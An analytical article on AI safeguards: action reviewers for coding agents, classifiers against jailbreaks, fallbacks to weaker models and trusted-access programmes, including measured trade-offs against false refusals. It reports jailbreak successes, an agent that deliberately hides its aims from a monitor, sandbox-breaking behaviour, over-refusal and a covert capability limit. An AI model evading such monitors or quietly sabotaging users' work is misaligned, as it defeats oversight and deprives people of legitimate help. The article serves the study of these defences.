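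If a reviewer shares the agent's blind spots, it would become less useful as agents improve. Suppose an agent proposes 100 dangerous actions. In 80 cases the danger is obvious, and the reviewer misses 5% of them. In the other 20, the action looks reasonable to both models, and the reviewer misses 90%, so it misses 22 of the 100. If a better agent stops proposing the 80 obvious ones, the reviewer will miss 18 of the remaining 20. Its miss rate rises from 22% to 90% even though the reviewer hasn't changed. Tests with clearly dangerous commands, such as the one with paid testers, would not show this.

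Using a reviewer from another company might help, and so might giving the reviewer different information. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shall We Approve?* that the same clean-up command can delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file the command refers to. A reviewer that reads only the command can't distinguish the two cases. Their system, Caper, first runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace with no internet access. It then gives the reviewer a short report of what happened, including changed files, attempted connections and any passwords the command read. If the reviewer approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

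On 682 tasks with a hidden danger, Caper allowed harm in 6.7%, while six existing systems allowed it in 14.8% to 21.2%. On 102 tasks where the danger was inside a tool the command used, Caper allowed harm in 7.8% and the others in 35.3% to 94.1%. Caper blocked 1.0% of the harmless versions of those tasks. The comparison included Anthropic's auto mode, but with a different classifier model, so the results don't measure the product as sold.

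Caper protects better with very few false alarms, so it improves the trade-off. Wu and colleagues found that showing the reviewer a prediction of the command's effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while showing the observed effects reduced both. Like other uses of rollback, the method works only for effects that the system can undo.

Trębacz and colleagues say that Auto-review does not defend against an agent that deliberately hides its aims, and that it needs to be used alongside other kinds of monitoring.

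### What still goes to a person

Both companies keep people involved in some decisions. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers depend on). An "ask" rule always prompts the user, even in auto mode. In Codex, users must still approve which apps the agent may control on their computer.

The customers Vorwerck interviewed make similar distinctions. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto turns off auto mode and checks each action when working on production infrastructure. A manager at the health company Garner does not let auto mode approve messages to other people. Mistakes in both cases are hard to undo, and the actions are infrequent enough for someone to read each one.

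In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers most often wanted agents to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code (65%), and 57% wanted them to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Ambiguous instructions were also a weakness of auto mode in AmPermBench. When instructions are ambiguous, a question such as "Which of these branches are yours?" may be a better safeguard than a request to approve a command, because the user has information that the agent and the reviewer lack, and can't answer the question by clicking "approve" out of habit.

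## Safety classifiers on public AI models

Companies that offer language models to the public also use classifiers to screen conversations, mainly to stop people from getting help with weapons or cyberattacks. Very few users want such help, so even a low false-alarm rate can block more harmless requests than harmful ones. Anthropic has redesigned its classifiers several times since early 2025. It has published how much each redesign reduced the performance loss, but has reported less consistently how protection changed.

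### A filter trained on written rules

A *jailbreak* is a way to get a model to give help that its safeguards should prevent. A *universal* jailbreak works on most dangerous questions in a field, such as chemical weapons, so someone who finds one doesn't need a new jailbreak for each question.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a filter built from a written list of rules, called a constitution. The rules might allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. Claude uses the rules to write many example questions and answers, some allowed and some forbidden, in several languages and styles. Two classifiers train on these examples, one to check what the user writes and the other to check what the model answers. They also train on harmless questions written by a contractor, to reduce false alarms.

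The classifiers lowered the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points. That is about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, a difference that could be due to chance.

In manual testing, 183 participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but the prototype refused too many harmless questions to be practical. In a later public demonstration, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. The first result therefore applies to the prototype, not to the version that added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. The demonstration was also easier to attack than a real product because participants got automatic feedback on how well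 they were doing.

### Reading the question and the answer together

The 2025 classifiers judged questions and answers separately, so they could miss answers that look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced them with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the question first and then, as the model writes its answer, checks that answer in the context of the question. This more than halved the rate at which attackers found serious jailbreaks, but the filter needed 50% more compute to run.

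The researchers offset the extra computation with a *cascade*, a sequence of checks that each use more computation than the last, like the two verdicts in Claude Code's auto mode. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes about 10% of them to a larger one, which makes the final decision. Because an alarm from the small classifier only leads to another check, the alarm threshold can be low enough to catch almost everything suspicious without annoying users. Together with newer classifiers and more efficient software, the cascade cut the computation by a factor of 5.4.

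The first check accounted for about 77% of the remaining compute overhead. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one. Running it on 100 exchanges therefore takes as much compute as 33 runs of the large classifier, which runs only ten times. Reducing the compute used by the first check would save the most.

### Probes that reuse the model's own calculations

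The final version replaces the small classifier with a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers that the language model produces anyway while it writes. These numbers are called *activations*. If ψ is the list of activations at a given point in the text, the probe estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful as

σ(w·ψ + b).

Here w contains a weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Training determines the values of w and b. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

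One of two changes to the training that reduce false alarms is to average the probe's score over 16 tokens, so a single alarming word is less likely to trigger the probe.

The second change deals with harmful exchanges that begin innocently. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, so if two examples share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the opening's score towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead give each point in the text more weight in training the higher the probe scores it. The probe then receives almost no penalty for giving a low score to the innocent opening of a harmful exchange, but a heavy one for a confident false alarm on a harmless exchange.

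When the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier examines the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. Combining them works well because their mistakes overlap less than those of two separate classifiers.

### Which older system is the baseline?

Cunningham and colleagues measured four designs, including their own version of the 2025 design. A jailbreak counts as serious here if it got answers to more than five of eight test questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

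| Design | Computing cost of the filter | Requests refused | Serious jailbreaks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

*Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, reports that refusals fell by 87%. That figure compares the new refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points from 2025. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the reduction is 32%. The two intermediate designs had slightly lower refusal rates than the final one.

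The 0.38-point figure came from a small sample and measured an increase in refusals, while the other figures are shares of all requests. Cunningham and colleagues also set their version of the older design to refuse about 0.1% of a public collection of conversations. Much of the 87% may therefore come from sampling error and a different threshold. The new rate is still low. It counts every refused request, including harmful ones, so the share of harmless requests refused can't be higher.

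The evidence for the fall in computing cost is stronger. The table compares the filters with each other and shows a reduction of 96.5%, similar to the fall implied by Anthropic's estimate of about 1%. That estimate alone would be weaker evidence because it applies to Claude Opus 4, a more expensive model than the one in the 2025 test, and the same filter adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a more expensive model.

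The evidence on protection is encouraging but limited. One serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 28 per million, which is above the 19 per million that attackers found in the older design. The three newer designs together had eight in 993,000 attempts, less than half the older rate. The comparison is imperfect because the test questions and rewards changed between designs. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,700 hours, but experts outside the reward programme found some for the cascade of two classifiers, with considerable effort.

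### Limited help instead of refusal

OpenAI changed how it trains its models to respond, rather than adding a better filter. It had previously trained them to either help or refuse, depending on what the user seemed to intend. With *safe completions*, a training method introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, the reward depends on the model's answer. An answer that breaks the safety policy loses reward, and loses more if the breach is serious. Safe answers get more reward if they are more helpful.

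This makes partial help worthwhile. Someone who asks about a toxic chemical might learn how to recognise and respond to exposure, but not how to make the chemical. A refusal can also earn some reward if it suggests a safe alternative.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that safe-completion training made models both safer and more helpful, particularly on requests with both harmless and harmful uses. The remaining failures were also less severe. The paper compares GPT-5 with the older o3, which differs in many other ways, but controlled experiments that varied the safety training provide stronger evidence and gave the same result. Partial answers can still leave out details that some users, such as toxicologists, need for legitimate work.

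### Handing a request to a weaker model

Anthropic launched its most capable public model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, the use of a model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the user receives a notice. This alternative to refusal is called a *fallback*.

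If the classifiers flag a share f of tasks, and the strong model would succeed on a share s of those, refusing them lowers the overall success rate by f × s. Falling back to a weaker model that succeeds on a share w of them lowers it by only f × (s − w). For example, suppose the classifiers flag 8% of tasks, on which the strong model would succeed 60% of the time and the weaker one 50%. Refusals would lower the overall success rate by 4.8 percentage points, and fallbacks would lower it by 0.8.

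The fallback protects against misuse only to the extent that the weaker model is less dangerous. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the launch reports that Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, as intended.

A weaker model can also be easier to attack. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) quotes Anthropic's finding that a later version, Fable 5.1, "measures slightly less aligned" with fallbacks than without them. This is because the fallback models answer some requests that the stronger model would have refused. In one of Anthropic's attack tests, none of the 2,826 answers directly from Fable 5.1 led to a successful attack, and every success involved the fallback model. The comparison is not quite fair, because the classifiers send the fallback model the most suspicious requests, but it does show that the product's safety depends on both models.

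### The same model with fewer safeguards

Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5, with some of the safeguards removed for vetted organisations. The difference between their scores on the same tasks therefore directly measures how much those safeguards reduce performance. According to Anthropic's system card, Fable 5 performs much like Mythos 5 on tasks where the classifiers stay inactive, and much like Opus 4.8 on tasks where they activate.

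Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, published in September, gives such a comparison for the next version. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 hard computing tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The safeguards therefore lowered the score by 5.1 percentage points, or about three tasks. The tasks cover subjects such as physics simulation and formal proofs, and none is about cybersecurity, according to paddo, so the loss came from false alarms.

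The exact size of the loss is uncertain because each score has a standard error of about two points. Anthropic attributes the loss to earlier, less precise cybersecurity safeguards, so it may be smaller for users of the released version.

By November, the measured gap on another benchmark, Terminal-Bench-Science, was 0.7 points, which is well within the usual margin of error. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. The two benchmarks contain different tasks and may trigger the classifiers at different rates, so the drop from 5.1 points to 0.7 doesn't show that the classifiers now reduce performance less.

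Changes in safeguards can also be mistaken for changes in a model's ability. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, Fable 5 scored 17.1% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a zero on every task where the safeguards intervened, so some of the improvement may have come from changes in the safeguards or the scoring rather than in the model's ability.

### What outside testers measured

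Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions. A session can include many requests, so the share of requests that triggered one was probably much lower. If each request independently had a 0.1% chance of triggering a fallback, about 5% of sessions with 50 requests would include at least one fallback. The session rate is therefore not comparable with the earlier classifiers' refusal rate of 0.05% of requests.

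*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, describes how outside testers dealt with the fallbacks. Artificial Analysis found them on about 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index and counted Opus 4.8's answers towards Fable 5's score. Vals AI published two scores, one that included the fallback answers and one that counted every blocked request as a failure.

| Vals AI test | With fallback answers | Blocked requests count as failures |
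|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall index barely changed, but the science score fell by almost 38 points. That drop is the share of questions that Opus 4.8 answered correctly after the classifiers blocked Fable 5, so the classifiers must have blocked at least that share of a standard set of science questions.

The two scores reflect what different customers get when a question is blocked. Users of Anthropic's apps automatically get the weaker model's answer, while developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal unless they turn on the fallback. Neither score measures how much the classifiers reduce performance, because the testers had no access to Mythos 5 and could not know how well it would have done on the blocked questions.

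Comparing blocked tasks with other tasks doesn't solve this problem. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks that Opus 4.8 took over. But those tasks may have been harder.

The safeguards also reduce privacy. Anthropic keeps prompts and answers for 30 days to look for misuse. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, did not run its verified evaluation because it declined to let Anthropic keep its secret questions. Anthropic has since announced a system that stores the data on business customers' own infrastructure.

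### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 initially had one safeguard that operated without notifying users. It limited help with developing the most advanced language models, because Anthropic worried about speeding up competitors who might lack adequate safety measures. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use its visible filters, but called this restriction the damaging part of the safety story. Goldman's *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reported that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage".

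Anthropic apologised within days and replaced the hidden limit with a visible fallback. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), it explained that people can repeatedly test a visible safeguard for weak points, so making one robust enough takes time. It added that a hidden safeguard can be narrower and cause very few false alarms.

Users can't work around a false alarm they don't know about. If they see a fallback notice, they can rephrase the question, use another model or report the mistake. Without a notice, they may take a deliberately limited answer as a sign that their idea was bad and abandon it. Hidden limits also prevent users and outside testers from counting false alarms, so they have to rely on the company's own figures.

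### Five versions of Fable's safeguards

The table shows what Anthropic reported about harmless requests and about protection as it changed Fable's safeguards during 2026.

| Version | Effect on users | Evidence on protection |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | No universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of an outside cybersecurity test |
| Fable 5, July | More false alarms in coding | Blocks over 99% of attempts with one reported technique |
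| Fable 5, August | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Still "generally" reacts to harmful and dual-use research |
| Fable 5.1, September | 60% fewer cybersecurity false alarms | No critical jailbreak found |
| Fable 5.2, November | About 55% fewer blocks | Said to be as robust as before |

The July version was a response to an emergency. Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and on June 12 the US government imposed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone until July 1.

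Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the new classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding and debugging. This is the only catch rate in the table, and it covers a single technique. Anthropic also found that much weaker models could identify the same software flaws, and concluded that the technique had not exposed any of Fable 5's most dangerous abilities. If that is right, the stricter classifier interrupts many developers more often while adding little protection against serious attacks.

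Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this buffer a *safety margin*. A jailbreak that gets slightly past the classifier may then reach only harmless material. The margin was much larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how, for the August change, staff rewrote the biology rules with advice from experts, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. Anthropic reports that the new classifier is better at distinguishing harmless requests from those with possible harmful uses. The company confirmed that the classifier still generally blocks harmful content, but the announcement doesn't give the share it blocked before or after the change. A better classifier and a smaller safety margin would both reduce fallbacks, so the 85% figure alone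 doesn't show how much each contributed.

Part of the reduction in blocks in September came from a rule change. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which the earlier safeguards blocked, but not to develop ways to exploit them. Blocks would therefore have fallen even if the classifier had become no more accurate. The change may well be sensible, since defending software ordinarily involves finding its flaws, but whether protection stayed the same depends on how useful such searches are to attackers. Anthropic still chose a wider safety margin for the new model because the model was better at cybersecurity.

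*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40% in early testing of Fable 5.2. If these two categories made up nearly all the blocks, the total reduction of 55% implies that about three quarters of the old blocks concerned cybersecurity. Biology's share would then have risen from about a quarter to a third, even though biology blocks also became less common.

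The number of blocks can also fall because the users who triggered them have left. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of a company that directs requests to different AI models, who said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic could separate the effect of a redesign from a change in users by running the old and new classifiers on the same requests. If that test included a fixed set of known harmful requests, it would also provide the missing data on what share of them each classifier catches.

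### A small average and a large loss

An average fallback rate is averaged over all users, including many who never ask about biology or security. Fable 5's classifiers covered most biology requests at launch, and Vals AI found that they blocked nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. The loss in performance fell mostly on people who work or study in those fields. People in other fields, such as accounting, might never have noticed the safeguards.

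After the August redesign, patients trying to understand a lab result and students learning basic biology saw far fewer fallbacks, and doctors got more help with clinical work. But requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, by then the fallback model for biology. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

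For example, suppose that 50 of 10,000 sessions belong to research biologists, and consider only biology fallbacks.

| | Before the redesign | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists' sessions with a fallback | 48 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Other sessions with a fallback | 352 of 9,950 | 12 of 9,950 |
| All sessions with a fallback | 4.0% | 0.6% |
| Biologists' share of the fallbacks | 12% | 80% |

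In this example, total fallbacks fall by 85%, as they did in Anthropic's test, but biologists get as many as before. They are 0.5% of users and now account for four fifths of the remaining fallbacks. A company that reported only the overall rate could describe the problem as almost solved.

A filter set to refuse very little overall can still wrongly refuse some groups of users more often than others. In Cunningham and colleagues' tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, although every filter refused the same share of general conversations. Reporting the false-alarm rate separately for doctors, biologists, security engineers and other affected groups would show these differences.

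A fallback is also a bigger loss in some jobs than in others. A student can learn about cell division from Opus 5 almost as well as from Fable 5, but a scientist designing a new protein may need Fable 5 because Opus 5 can't do the work. A count of fallbacks doesn't measure the scientist's loss, which depends on how much better Fable 5 is at such tasks.

### Trusted access

Some harmful requests have the same wording as harmless ones. Vaccine researchers may have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and an attacker can copy their questions word for word. No classifier can distinguish the two from the conversation alone. Checking who is asking provides the missing information.

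Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 virology requests, 990 from researchers and ten from attackers. Blocking them all stops the attackers but loses 990 useful answers. If a verification programme approves the researchers who sent 800 of the requests, and no attackers, only 190 useful answers are lost and all ten attackers' requests are still blocked. If it also approves an attacker who sent two of the ten, the share of attackers' requests blocked drops from 100% to 80%. Protection then depends on how well the programme vets people and whether approved users keep their accounts secure.

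Anthropic expanded access to Mythos in stages. At launch, only a small group of organisations that defend important software could use Mythos 5. By September, a Life Sciences Verification Program had enrolled its first participants in partnership with the US government, and Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations to apply for Mythos through that programme or the Cyber Verification Program. The life sciences programme relaxes only the restrictions relevant to life sciences work.

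Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code for flaws. They get the stronger model's findings about their code but cannot ask it for anything else, so Anthropic can offer this benefit to more people than it would trust with direct access to the model.

OpenAI has a similar programme for biologists. *Life science research special access program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. Selected institutions get more detailed answers after OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and what they plan to do. Only institutions with a service agreement are eligible, which may leave independent researchers and small laboratories with the standard safeguards even if their work is harmless.
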